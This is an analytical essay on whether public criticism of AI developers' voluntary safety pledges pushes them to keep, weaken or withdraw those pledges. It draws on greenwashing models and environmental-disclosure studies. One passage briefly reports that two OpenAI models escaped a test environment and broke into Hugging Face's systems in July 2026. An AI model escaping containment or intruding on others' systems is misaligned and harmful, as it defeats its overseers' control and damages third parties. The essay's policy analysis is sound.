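# Whether criticism of corporate safety commitments leads firms to withdraw pledges

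## Safety pledges, criticism of them and the ways a company can respond

A safety pledge is a company's voluntary public promise to do or not do something for the sake of safety. Since 2023, most leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence have made such pledges, some to governments and some on their own websites. Watchdog groups, journalists and former employees compare the pledges with what the companies do and publicise the gaps they find. Observers disagree about what this publicity achieves. It may push a company to keep its word. It may also lead the company to see the pledge as a liability, drop it, and make a vaguer one or none the next time.

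OpenAI went through a short version of this in spring 2025. Its policy on dangerous AI capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, included a promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models. In these tests, a model is trained further on a dangerous task, such as designing a novel bioweapon, to see how well it can do it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that only OpenAI had committed to this. He admired the commitment but could not tell from public reports whether the company was keeping it. By 11 April 2025 the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testing from months to days, as Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed. According to The Decoder, the newspaper also found that OpenAI had run the fine-tuned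 tests only on older, less capable models. On 15 April the company released *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Adler complained that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he said he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

Critics pointed out that the company's practices did not match its pledge, and the company resolved the mismatch by withdrawing the pledge. It is harder to tell whether the criticism influenced the withdrawal.

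### What companies pledge

Companies make some pledges to governments. In July 2023 seven companies accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). An outsider can check some of these commitments fairly easily, such as the promise to publish a report on the capabilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model. Others, such as the promise to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, are almost impossible to check. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only models more powerful than anything released by mid-2023. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially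 the same issues.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, go further. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.

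AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves the first version of the text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which the company would deem a severe risk intolerable unless it could reduce it. The signatory also had to explain how it had chosen the thresholds, describe its safeguards, assign staff and resources to the work, and report publicly on its progress in implementing these commitments, except for commercially sensitive details and information that would itself increase risk. The strongest promise, in paragraph IV, is not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed this as a commitment to halt dangerous models, and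 said that regulation would have to accompany it.

Under the Seoul text, each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", so a company is free to choose a threshold that it expects never to reach. Under the preamble, the signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future", but a company that changes its approach must give the public an update with its reasons. On a plain reading, then, a signatory can weaken its framework and stay within the agreement, but only if it publicly explains why. OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, said on the day that her company particularly welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science.

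Safety frameworks are another kind of pledge, and companies were writing them before the Seoul summit called for them. A safety framework is a published document in which a company names dangerous AI capabilities and states what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December. The most demanding frameworks have contained a pause commitment, a pledge to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, describes the Preparedness Framework as voluntary but notes that the European Union's AI Act has obliged frontier developers since August 2025 to have a policy of this type. A company under this obligation can still loosen its policy, but it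 is harder for it to abandon the policy altogether.

Companies also pledge to ban certain uses of their systems. Several developers, for example, once broadly prohibited military work but now seek it.

The loosest pledges are informal assurances by staff. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, one reader recalled many conversations in which Anthropic employees distinguished any "vague promises" about not advancing the state of AI capabilities from the Responsible Scaling Policy itself. The employees called the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Because informal assurances leave no written record, the two sides can later disagree in good faith about whether anyone made a promise.

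### Four different complaints

Critics of these pledges make different complaints, the simplest of which is that a company broke a pledge still in force. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached that level. Johnson conceded that the wording left room for dispute. The threshold refers to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and nobody outside the company could say whether the flaws in this incident qualified.

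An older case shows that the factual basis for criticism can be uncertain. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four developers were said to have agreed at the UK's Bletchley summit in November 2023 to let government testers examine their models before release, and Politico reported the following April that three of them had yet to do so. In the discussion under *RobertM's Shortform*, one participant had heard privately, from people at the UK institute and at one of the companies, that the Politico article was very wrong. Another thought that companies bear some responsibility for what the public believes they have promised, though not for rebutting every rumour.

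A second complaint is that a pledge is too weak even if the company keeps it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The assessment also found commitments too vague for readers to tell whether companies had kept them, so a company with a vague enough pledge avoids the complaint that Calvin and Johnson made.

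Other critics object that a company has weakened or withdrawn earlier promises. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) covers the July 2026 safety index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts".

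Finally, some say that the company should never have made the pledge. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* makes this criticism in its commentary on Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause commitment. It argues that if Anthropic was never going to pause on its own, admitting this is better than pretending otherwise, but that the company still has to answer for "making promises that were inevitably going to be broken", even if breaking them was right.

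A company can't satisfy all its critics at once. If it responds to the charge that its pledges are weak by promising more, critics who look for breaches have more to check. If it withdraws a pledge it was failing to keep, it can no longer breach that pledge and partly satisfies critics who thought it unrealistic, but it invites the charge of backsliding. Whether criticism leads to withdrawal therefore probably depends on what the critics are complaining about.

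### What a company can do about it

| Response | What the company does | What outsiders can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Does what the pledge requires | The same pledge |
| Explain | Keeps the text and argues that its conduct fits | The same pledge, on the company's reading |
| Reword | Changes the text | The new text, which may be clearer or weaker |
| Withdraw openly | Drops or weakens the pledge, with an announcement and reasons | The reasons and whatever remains |
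| Withdraw quietly | Drops or weakens the pledge without announcing the change | Archived copies, if anyone kept them |
| Restore | Reinstates a pledge it had dropped or weakened | The old pledge again |
| Make no further pledge | Promises nothing new | Nothing new |

In February 2026, critics said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required, and OpenAI responded by explaining its decision. Nolan reports that the company said the safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to operate independently for long periods, which this model had not shown. An explanation like this commits the company to an interpretation of its framework. After the Hugging Face incident, Johnson pointed out that the models involved plainly had such autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

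These responses can overlap. Rewording that weakens a pledge is also a withdrawal, whether open or quiet. The April 2025 case is hard to classify as either, because OpenAI announced its new framework on its website, but Adler still called the reduction quiet. The sensible test is whether the company told readers which promise it had dropped, not just that there was a new version.

Making no further pledge is the response that outsiders are least likely to notice. It produces no edited page and no announcement.

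### The argument over a "wall of shame"

The main argument for publicising broken pledges is that companies would be less willing to break them if doing so hurt them more. In an online discussion of an article that accused Anthropic of backpedalling, one participant suggested that a watchdog organisation run a "wall of shame" website, which would perhaps push companies to put a little more effort into safety. A reader of the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, listed ways that abandoning a pledge might hurt a company. The company looks untrustworthy to the public, to regulators and to its own employees. It may face claims of deceptive advertising if it used the safety practice to sell a product, and claims from shareholders if it is publicly traded. Large organisations also build teams and procedures around a pledge, and find these hard to dismantle. The reader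 drew on experience of voluntary commitments in other industries but gave no examples, so the list shows how publicity could deter companies, but not how strongly it does.

The same reader worried that some criticism could have the opposite effect. Companies see little reason to adopt a framework if outsiders respond that it "didn't mean anything anyway" and move on to a new demand.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who rates AI companies' safety practices at his site AI Lab Watch, had reservations about a wall of shame because he thought it discourages companies from making nontrivial, falsifiable commitments. He also thought companies that make several substantive pledges and keep only some of them are usually better than companies that pledge nothing. Still, he thought someone could do a wall of shame well with enough nuance.

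Either of these reservations could be right without the other. The first is a prediction about how companies will behave, and the second concerns what we can infer from a broken pledge. If one company makes ten checkable pledges and keeps seven, while another makes none, the wall of shame will have three entries for the first company and none for the second. A visitor to the site will probably draw the wrong conclusion about which company takes more care, even if neither changes its behaviour in response.

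Another participant in the discussion proposed a table as a remedy, with a column for each company and a row for each thing that companies should do. A cell would be black if the company never said it would do the thing, orange if it said it would, and green if it does. Black is the worst rating, so a company that made no pledges would not appear to have a clean record. Deleting a pledge would turn an orange cell black, whereas on a wall of shame it leaves the company with fewer pledges it can be listed for breaking.

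Stein-Perlman called this progress but objected that nearly all existing commitments are too weak or too vague, that companies do not word them in a standard way, and that promises about the future are easy to make. A vague promise would turn a cell orange as readily as a precise one. His larger concern was that companies would comply with weak policies and still be unsafe, so he thought tracking compliance was overrated. This is a reason to care less about pledges in general, but it does not settle whether exposure strengthens or weakens existing ones. That depends on whether a company loses more by breaking a pledge, withdrawing it or never having made it. A simple formal model can make this comparison exact.

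### How to tell whether criticism caused a withdrawal

Criticism can only have caused a decision that came after it, so the first thing to check is the order of events. The OpenAI example barely meets this condition. The article appeared on 11 April 2025 and the revised policy on 15 April, and a company is unlikely to rewrite a policy of this kind in four days. If outside pressure played a part, it more likely came from Adler's earlier essay or private questions from journalists than from the published article. OpenAI may also have decided to drop the requirement long before, and the tests may have lapsed for the same reason.

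The reasons a company gives for withdrawing a pledge help a little in judging whether criticism led to the withdrawal. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued when it gave up its pause commitment that pausing while rivals carried on would leave less responsible developers in the lead. It also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because the declaration would trigger very costly safeguards. Neither reason is that critics had made the pledge too burdensome to keep. But a company has good reason to present a withdrawal as a matter of principle, so its failure to mention critics is only weak evidence that they had no influence. An admission that criticism drove the decision would be much stronger evidence that they did.

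Competition, the cost of safeguards, a change of government or a new law can each lead a company to drop a pledge that nobody has criticised. Advances in the company's own models deserve particular attention as another possible cause. A pledge about what to do with a very dangerous model requires almost nothing of a company while its models are harmless. As models approach the danger threshold, the pledge becomes harder to keep, and critics start to check whether the company is keeping it. Criticism and withdrawal would then occur together even if neither affected the other. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

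The same caution applies when a company moves towards its pledge. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI classed a model, Astra, as Critical for the first time. About five weeks earlier, Calvin and Johnson had asked why it had not given that classification to the models in the July incident, which did not include Astra. OpenAI attributed its decision to new evidence and further evaluations of Astra.

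The best evidence would come from comparing criticised companies with similar ones that nobody criticised. If the uncriticised companies dropped the same pledge at the same time, criticism probably was not the cause. Such companies are scarce, because critics watch all the leading developers, and the Future of Life Institute faulted four of them at once. A more practical test is whether a single company, when revising its framework, dropped the promises critics had singled out more often than those they had ignored.

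### Companies missing from the record

A list of broken promises can include only companies that made promises. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven companies with published policies and seven signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and NVIDIA, that had not yet published one. By signing, those seven had at least exposed themselves to criticism for being late. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba appeared in neither group.

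The Future of Life Institute's index avoids part of this problem by grading nine companies on the same 37 indicators, whatever they had promised. The four companies that its reviewers accused of weakening their pause commitments also ranked highest, according to the placings and grades in Axios. Anthropic came first with a C+, while DeepSeek received a failing grade. This weakly supports Stein-Perlman's view that a company with some broken pledges tends to be better than a company with none. The grades are based largely on public policies and disclosures, so a company that publishes more has more chances to score. Two of the three companies with failing grades, xAI and Mistral, had also signed the Seoul commitments, so a tally of broken Seoul commitments would count against them too. It would leave out DeepSeek, which had not signed.

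## When a penalty for broken promises makes companies promise less

Activists often criticize a company that claims to be virtuous and falls short more harshly than one that never made the claim. In 2002 a group of activists gave BP a mock award for "Beyond Petroleum", a rebranding campaign that highlighted its renewable energy. Exxon, for years one of the most vocal climate change sceptics, attracted less attention from activists. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, assume this pattern and work out how a company should respond. They conclude that activist pressure reduces misleading claims but also leads some companies with good environmental prospects to say less.

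### The Lyon–Maxwell model

The model has one company with two activities. Each activity turns out well for the environment with probability r, and badly otherwise. A good outcome adds u to the company's value, and a bad one adds a smaller amount, d. Everybody knows r. Before the outcomes become public, the manager learns each one with probability θ, and outsiders can't tell whether the manager has learnt it. The manager, who wants the highest possible share price, then decides what to disclose. The manager can withhold an outcome but can't lie about it, because outsiders can verify any disclosure.

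Investors price the company on what it reports and on what they infer from what it leaves out. An activist investigates whenever the manager reports a success in one of the company's two activities without reporting the outcome of the other. If the manager is hiding a failure, the activist proves it with probability α and runs a campaign that costs the company P. Lyon and Maxwell use "greenwash" to mean reporting good news while withholding known bad news. A company that reports nothing has made no claim, so the activist leaves it alone even if both activities went badly.

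In most situations the manager's choice is obvious. A manager who knows only of successes reports them, and one who knows only of failures reports nothing. The penalty matters when the manager knows of one success and one failure. Reporting both fixes the company's value at u + d. Reporting only the success raises the price, because investors think the manager may not know the other outcome, but it brings an expected penalty of αP. Reporting nothing carries no penalty, and the price depends on how well investors already thought of the company.

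Lyon and Maxwell solve for equilibria, in which the manager makes the best choice given investors' beliefs, and those beliefs are correct. With no penalty, every company with a mixed record reports only the success. If the expected penalty is at least u − d, the most a company could gain from greenwashing, no company greenwashes. Companies with a mixed record then report both outcomes if r is below 1/(2 − θ) and neither if r is above it.

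That threshold comes from comparing silence with a full report. When investors expect companies with mixed records to report them in full, they value a silent company at 2[(1 − r)d + r(1 − θ)u]/(1 − rθ). This is more than u + d, the value of a mixed-record company that reports in full, exactly when r is greater than 1/(2 − θ).

For smaller penalties the pattern is more gradual, and for some values the manager randomises between two options. The table applies Lyon and Maxwell's formulas to two companies with mixed records, with u = 1, d = 0 and θ = 0.5.

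| Expected penalty αP | Company with r = 0.4 reports | Company with r = 0.8 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The success only | The success only |
| 0.3 | Sometimes both, sometimes the success only | The success only |
| 0.45 | Both | Sometimes nothing, sometimes the success only |
| 0.6 | Both | Nothing |

The same penalty leads the dirtier company to disclose and the cleaner one to stay silent. Investors already expect the cleaner company to do well, so a confirmed success raises its share price only a little, while a confirmed failure lowers it a lot. The dirtier company gains more from a success and loses less from a failure, because investors expected less of it.

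The damage is limited, because the cleaner company still reports its successes when it knows of no failure. When it does go quiet, the public loses only a report that would have mentioned a success and left out a failure. Still, Lyon and Maxwell warn activists who want more disclosure that they may get less from companies like this.

### What the result depends on

The cleaner company can hide its record by staying silent only because investors can't tell whether it is withholding bad news or doesn't know its own results. As θ approaches one, investors assume that a silent manager is hiding something and mark down the share price, so companies with mixed records disclose everything. Lyon and Maxwell therefore advise activists to target companies that probably have bad outcomes and know their own record well. They also see a reason for governments to encourage environmental management systems,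 the internal procedures companies use to measure their impact. An AI developer known to test its models thoroughly is in a similar position, since it can't easily claim not to know what they can do.

The activist in the model also never makes a false accusation. *Greenhushing* is a company's deliberate silence about its environmental goals or achievements. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026) explains it with a different model, in which scrutiny is less reliable. The more a company publicises its efforts, the more likely stakeholders are to examine it, and even a well-run company may get a bad verdict. As a company's record improves, the best amount of publicity first rises and then falls. An audience that already thinks highly of a company learns little from another good verdict, while publicity still costs money.

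de Bettignies, Liu and Robinson (2020), in *Nothing but the Truth?*, reach a more cheerful conclusion by letting the market penalise silence. In their model a company first announces whether it is socially responsible, and nobody can verify the announcement. Later it may obtain a hard measure of its performance, such as its greenhouse gas emissions, which it can hide but not falsify. If such measures are rare, the market excuses a company that has none to show. If they are common, the market takes silence after a grand claim as a sign that the claim was false, and this discourages irresponsible companies from making the claim at all. Responsible companies carry on as before. Scrutiny reduces the number of claims here too, but the claims that disappear are the false ones. A fall in the number of safety pledges would likewise be no great loss if the missing pledges were ones that companies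 never meant to keep.

Criticism cannot improve a company's conduct in any of these models, because the company's environmental record, or its type, is fixed before anyone decides what to say about it. This is the biggest difference from a safety pledge, which a company can make true by spending money or time on it. The company can also withdraw the pledge before it comes due, and keeping it may take much more money or time than the company first expected.

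### A worked example with a pledge

The following example adds these options, using invented numbers that don't estimate anything about a real company. Suppose a pledge brings a company a benefit B, in trust or goodwill, and keeping it costs C. If the company breaks the pledge, outsiders notice with probability q, and if they notice, the company loses H, the breach penalty. If it withdraws the pledge, it gives up B and loses W, the exit penalty. A company that never made the pledge loses N, the silence penalty. In this example, B = 4, H = 10 and W = 2.

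| Choice | Payoff | C = 5, q = 0.2 | C = 5, q = 0.8 | C = 8, q = 0.2 | C = 8, q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pledge | B − C | −1 | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| Break it | B − qH | 2 | −4 | 2 | −4 |
| Withdraw it | −W | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Best choice | | Break | Keep | Break | Withdraw |

When critics rarely notice breaches, both companies break their pledges. When critics become four times as likely to notice breaches at both companies, the company whose pledge is easier to keep starts keeping it, and the other drops its pledge.

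Keeping the pledge costs C, breaking it costs qH on average, and withdrawing it costs B + W. The company chooses whichever costs least. More scrutiny or a harsher breach penalty raises qH, and at some point breaking the pledge is no longer the cheapest option. The company then keeps the pledge if C is smaller than B + W and withdraws it if C is larger. In the example, B + W is 6, so the company keeps a pledge that costs 5 and withdraws one that costs 8.

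So no breach penalty can make a company keep a pledge if the cost of keeping it, C, exceeds B + W. In these terms, Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally is that C had become very high.

A company that has not yet pledged can foresee this. With C = 5 and q = 0.8, its best option after pledging is to keep the pledge, for a payoff of −1, so it will pledge only if N is greater than 1. With q = 0.2, it would have pledged even if there were no penalty for staying silent, because it could expect to get away with a breach. Scrutiny that makes one company keep its pledge can therefore deter another from pledging. A company will make a pledge and keep it only if C is smaller than each of qH, B + W and B + N.

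### What this means for critics

Publicity about breaches is most useful when pledges cost little to keep and companies break them because nobody is checking. This situation may be common. Lu (2025) studied corporate emissions targets that ended in 2020 and found that the media had covered only three of the 88 companies that missed theirs. For expensive pledges, more publicity about breaches mainly speeds up withdrawal, unless something else changes too.

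Critics could change the exit penalty, W. Suppose that W rises from 2 to 5 and q rises to 0.9. The company with C = 8 now keeps its pledge, because keeping it has a payoff of −4, while breaking it and withdrawing it each have a payoff of −5. But a harsher penalty for withdrawing also discourages newcomers who don't know how high C will be for them. If a company thinks C is equally likely to be 5 or 8, its expected payoff from pledging is −1.5 when W is 2 and −2.5 when W is 5. The silence penalty must then exceed 2.5, up from 1.5, for the company to pledge.

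Critics could also raise the silence penalty, N. The "wall of shame" would raise q and perhaps H but not N, whereas the colour-coded table, which counts missing promises against a company, would raise N as well. But if the penalty for silence exceeds the penalty for withdrawal, a company can do best by making the pledge now and withdrawing it when it comes due. This happens, for example, when N = 3, W = 2, C = 8 and q = 0.8.

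There is also a case for not punishing companies that make no pledges. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model pairs of AI developers racing for a prize over many rounds. Safe work is slower and costs more, while unsafe work may cause a disaster that wipes out the winner's gains. The two developers can agree beforehand to work safely. Only a developer that breaks this agreement is punished, and the punishment slows it down. When the risk is low, this arrangement slows development less than punishing all unsafe work would. It can also reduce unsafe work at intermediate levels of risk, where each developer gains by working unsafely but everyone would be better off if nobody did.

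Refusing to pledge has a drawback in this model, though. Over part of the intermediate range, the most successful developers work safely with partners who have also committed and unsafely with everyone else. A company that publishes a safety framework on its own website has usually made no such deal with its rivals. If rivals behave the same way whether or not it pledges, the model's good results may not carry over. A missing pledge also doesn't necessarily mean a company is unsafe, since at the highest levels of risk in the model the most common strategy is to work safely without committing to anything.

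Critics' accuracy also matters. In the example, critics never harm a company that keeps its pledge. Suppose instead that they sometimes wrongly accuse such a company, and that a wrong accusation harms it as much as a real breach. With C = 5 and q = 0.8, a chance of wrongful accusation just over 10% is enough to make the company withdraw a pledge it would otherwise have kept.

### Where the example is too simple

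The example treats a pledge as something a company has to keep only once. A promise to test every new model has to be kept repeatedly, which has mixed effects. If outsiders have an independent one-in-five chance of noticing a breach on each occasion, they have about an 89% chance of noticing at least once over ten occasions. A company caught once may also find that nobody believes its next pledge, which makes H larger, and both effects make breaking the promise less attractive.

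But repetition also makes keeping a pledge less attractive when C is greater than B. The company with C = 5 loses 1 each time it keeps its pledge, but loses 2 only once if it withdraws. If it expects the pledge to come due three times, it loses less by withdrawing at the start. A one-off exit penalty can therefore hold a company to such a pledge for at most W/(C − B) occasions. The pledge will last longer only if the damage from withdrawing it also lasts, for example because outsiders discount the company's later promises.

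Adding employees to the example makes it more encouraging for critics. Staff can see breaches that outsiders miss, which raises q. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* lists recruitment among the benefits of a good sustainability reputation, and a company that recruits people on the strength of its safety pledges may lose some of them if it drops a pledge, which raises W.

Employees who care about what the company does, rather than whether it is consistent, have a different effect. Suppose that unsafe conduct leads to resignations that lower the company's payoff by another 3, regardless of what it has promised. With C = 8 and q = 0.8, keeping the pledge still yields −4, but withdrawing it and then acting unsafely now yields −5, so the company keeps its pledge. The silence penalty needed to make it pledge also falls from 2 to 1, because staying silent no longer spares it the resignations.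 Penalties for unsafe conduct itself, from employees or anyone else, therefore don't discourage pledges the way penalties for inconsistency do. However, they are harder to apply, because somebody has to judge what counts as unsafe, and a broken promise is easier to document.

Critics also don't really choose H, W and N. Lyon and Maxwell's activist follows a fixed rule, and real critics are many people who don't answer to each other. One critic may want to go easy on a company that withdraws a pledge openly and gives its reasons, but can't promise that the others will. Punishing also takes work, and in Han and colleagues' model some developers leave that work to others. As a result, breaches probably attract the most attention and silence attracts the least, even if most critics would prefer otherwise. Penalties also differ between companies. Eco-Business' *‘Boys will be boys’* describes research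 in which consumers punished greenwashing, except by companies they already regarded as dirty.

Critics who disagree with each other make pledging riskier. *Silence is safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2022) shows that companies that dislike risk may stay silent when they don't know what their audience wants, because silence makes the outcome depend less on the audience's preferences. A pause commitment could please a company's safety researchers and alarm its investors. If the company can't tell which group will matter more, it may prefer to say nothing, even if the two reactions would cancel out on average.

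A law can do some of what uncoordinated critics can't. In the working-paper version of *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2006) thought mandatory disclosure could work better than activists, though the necessary penalties might be too large to be politically acceptable. They suggested combining disclosure rules with activist pressure and better internal measurement. In the pledge example, a legal duty to have a safety policy means companies can't withdraw their pledge or decline to make one, but they can still write a vague policy.

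### Vague pledges

Suppose the company can replace its pledge with a vaguer one that it can keep without giving anything up and that nobody can show it has broken. Let V be the benefit of the vague pledge and G what the company loses through criticism of the change. With V = 2 and G = 1, rewording brings a net benefit of 1. When q is 0.2, both companies in the example still prefer to break the original pledge, which brings a net benefit of 2. When q rises to 0.8, both reword it, including the company with C = 5, which scrutiny had led to keep its pledge when rewording was not an option.

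A company does better by keeping a precise pledge than by rewording it only when C is less than B − V + G, which equals 3 here. The option of making a pledge vaguer can therefore undo much of the good that scrutiny does. How much it undoes depends on V, the credit that audiences give to vague promises. If audiences treated a vague pledge as no pledge, rewording would be no better than withdrawing. Stein-Perlman's objection that most commitments are too vague for the colour-coded table amounts to a worry that V would stay high.

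People seem to become vaguer when someone is watching. In the experiments in *What happens in vagueness*, one participant tried to recruit another to help take money from a third. When a participant playing a police officer was watching, the recruiters sent vaguer messages, but they usually still succeeded. The participants were individuals in an economic game, so the results are weak evidence of how a company's lawyers would draft a policy. But they do show that vague language can protect a speaker from an observer while the intended audience still understands it. A company might hope that a vague safety pledge will reassure customers in the same way.

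One remedy is to insist on precise pledges. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight White House commitments and found performance particularly weak on third-party reporting and on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. It recommends that future commitments be clearly defined, suited to each company's role and publicly verifiable. Clear definitions and verification raise q and make vague wording harder to use, but on their own they would push a company with C = 8 towards withdrawing or not signing. Suiting pledges to each company's role could offset this, since a pledge limited to what is relevant to a company's business should cost less to keep.

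## Evidence from environmental claims

Researchers have far more data on scrutiny of environmental reporting than on scrutiny of AI safety pledges. Thousands of companies publish figures on their environmental impact, researchers can follow those companies for years, and outsiders can check some of the figures. In some studies of these reports, scrutiny is associated with greater honesty, while in others it is associated with silence, even from companies that have something good to report.

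### Where scrutiny went with honest reporting

The largest study, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou's *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), covers 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries, from 2004 to 2007. It examines one kind of greenwashing, in which a company reports many minor environmental indicators but omits the most important ones. The *Appendices to Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* define a company's score as its absolute disclosure ratio minus its weighted disclosure ratio. Roughly, the absolute ratio is the share of relevant indicators that the company reports, and the weighted ratio gives important indicators more weight. If a company reports eight of ten indicators, but the two it omits account for 70% of the damage it does, its score is 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5. A company that reports all ten scores zero.

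In *Environmental disclosure* (2016), a summary for general readers, Marquis and colleagues report that companies that did more environmental damage greenwashed less than cleaner ones. They were especially unlikely to greenwash if their home country had many environmental campaign groups or strong civil liberties. Their explanation is that heavy polluters have more to hide, but the attention they attract from regulators and campaigners, who might catch them, matters more. The finding fits the Lyon–Maxwell model, in which a dirtier company starts admitting its failures at a lower penalty than a cleaner one does.

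Environmentally damaging companies that had listed their shares on a foreign stock exchange also greenwashed less. Marquis and colleagues think this is because their managers come to accept the transparency that foreign exchanges expect, so fear of critics may have little to do with it.

In *When Do Firms Greenwash?*, an earlier version of the research with 4,484 companies, Marquis and Toffel (2012) separated companies exposed to environmental criticism in particular from those that were just well known. They found that being well known reduced selective disclosure only where campaign groups and other parts of civil society were also watching.

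The studies infer scrutiny from the damage a company does and from conditions in its home country, but don't record whether anybody criticised the company. Marquis and Toffel, in an earlier manuscript of *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, defend using the home country on the grounds that most senior managers work there. But countries with many campaign groups differ from others in many ways, and more than half the companies came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan.

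Under the formula, a company that reports nothing gets 0 − 0, the same score as a company that reports everything. A low score therefore means that a company isn't misleading people in this particular way, but the company may not be open. This makes it hard to tell from the score whether scrutiny leads companies to be honest or silent.

### Checking the claims against fuel records

*Greenwash vs. Brownwash* (Kim and Lyon, 2014) compares the cuts in greenhouse gas emissions that 54 American electric utilities claimed with the cuts they actually made. The utilities reported their cuts to a voluntary government registry between 1995 and 2003. They also had to file fuel records with a federal regulator, and a company officer who certified false records could face significant penalties. Because the amount of coal, gas and oil a utility burns largely determines its carbon emissions, Kim and Lyon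 could calculate the actual cuts from these records.

Kim and Lyon subtract a utility's actual emissions cut from the cut it reported, then divide by the reported cut. A utility that claimed 100,000 tonnes and achieved 80,000 scores 20%. One that claimed 80,000 and achieved 100,000 scores −25%, and they call this understatement "brownwash". The median score was 5.5%. Many utilities reported their cuts fairly accurately, but many others overstated or understated them.

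Growing utilities tended to overstate their environmental work. Kim and Lyon argue that this is because a growing utility needs permits for new plants, and regulators go easier on companies that look green. Utilities in deregulated markets tended to understate theirs, particularly when profits were low. Deregulation removes a utility's guaranteed return and leaves it more dependent on investors, who may regard environmental work as a waste of money. Kim and Lyon cite two studies in which share prices fell by about 1% when companies announced voluntary emissions cuts.

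Both distortions were smaller in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation. The table gives Kim and Lyon's estimates for a state with no members and a state with the average membership in their data (1.7 per thousand citizens).

| Change at the utility | Result | No Sierra Club members | Average membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate rises by 1% | More overstatement | 63.2% | 22.6% |
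| Net income falls by $1 billion in a deregulated market | More understatement | 188.1% | 133.4% |

A fall of a billion dollars would be extreme for most utilities, so the comparison between the two states is more informative than the size of the percentages. An average level of Sierra Club membership removed about 64% of the effect of growth on overstatement and about 29% of the effect of low profits on understatement. The statistical evidence is also weaker for understatement. Two other measures of scrutiny, the environmental voting records of a state's politicians and the state's enforcement actions against polluters, had effects in the same direction.

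Kim and Lyon's study is the best evidence here that scrutiny can make companies more accurate, because scrutiny reduced both overstatement and understatement. If scrutiny simply scared companies, utilities in heavily watched states would have understated more. Kim and Lyon also compared each utility with itself in other years, so permanent differences between utilities can't explain the result. Still, Sierra Club membership partly reflects the views of local customers and voters, and utilities may have been responding to them instead of to campaigners.

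### Companies that stayed out or kept quiet

All 54 utilities had chosen to join the registry. In a 2011 study that they summarise, Kim and Lyon had found that pressure from environmental groups made utilities less likely to join. So the same sort of pressure seems to have made some utilities report more accurately and kept others from reporting at all.

The public may not have lost much when utilities did not participate. As a group, participants reported cuts while their emissions rose, whereas non-participants' emissions fell, so ranking the two groups by their claims would have put them in the wrong order. Non-participants deserve only limited credit, though, because they were more likely to be shrinking, and a utility burns less fuel when it generates less electricity.

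*Strategic Silence* (Carlos and Lewis, 2017) found that companies sometimes withhold accurate, flattering news about themselves. The study followed members of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a prominent environmental certification, over several years to see when they publicised their membership. Companies under reputational threat were less likely to do so if the threat seemed to directly contradict what the certification implied. For example, a pollution scandal should make a company more reluctant to mention its sustainability credentials than an accounting scandal would.

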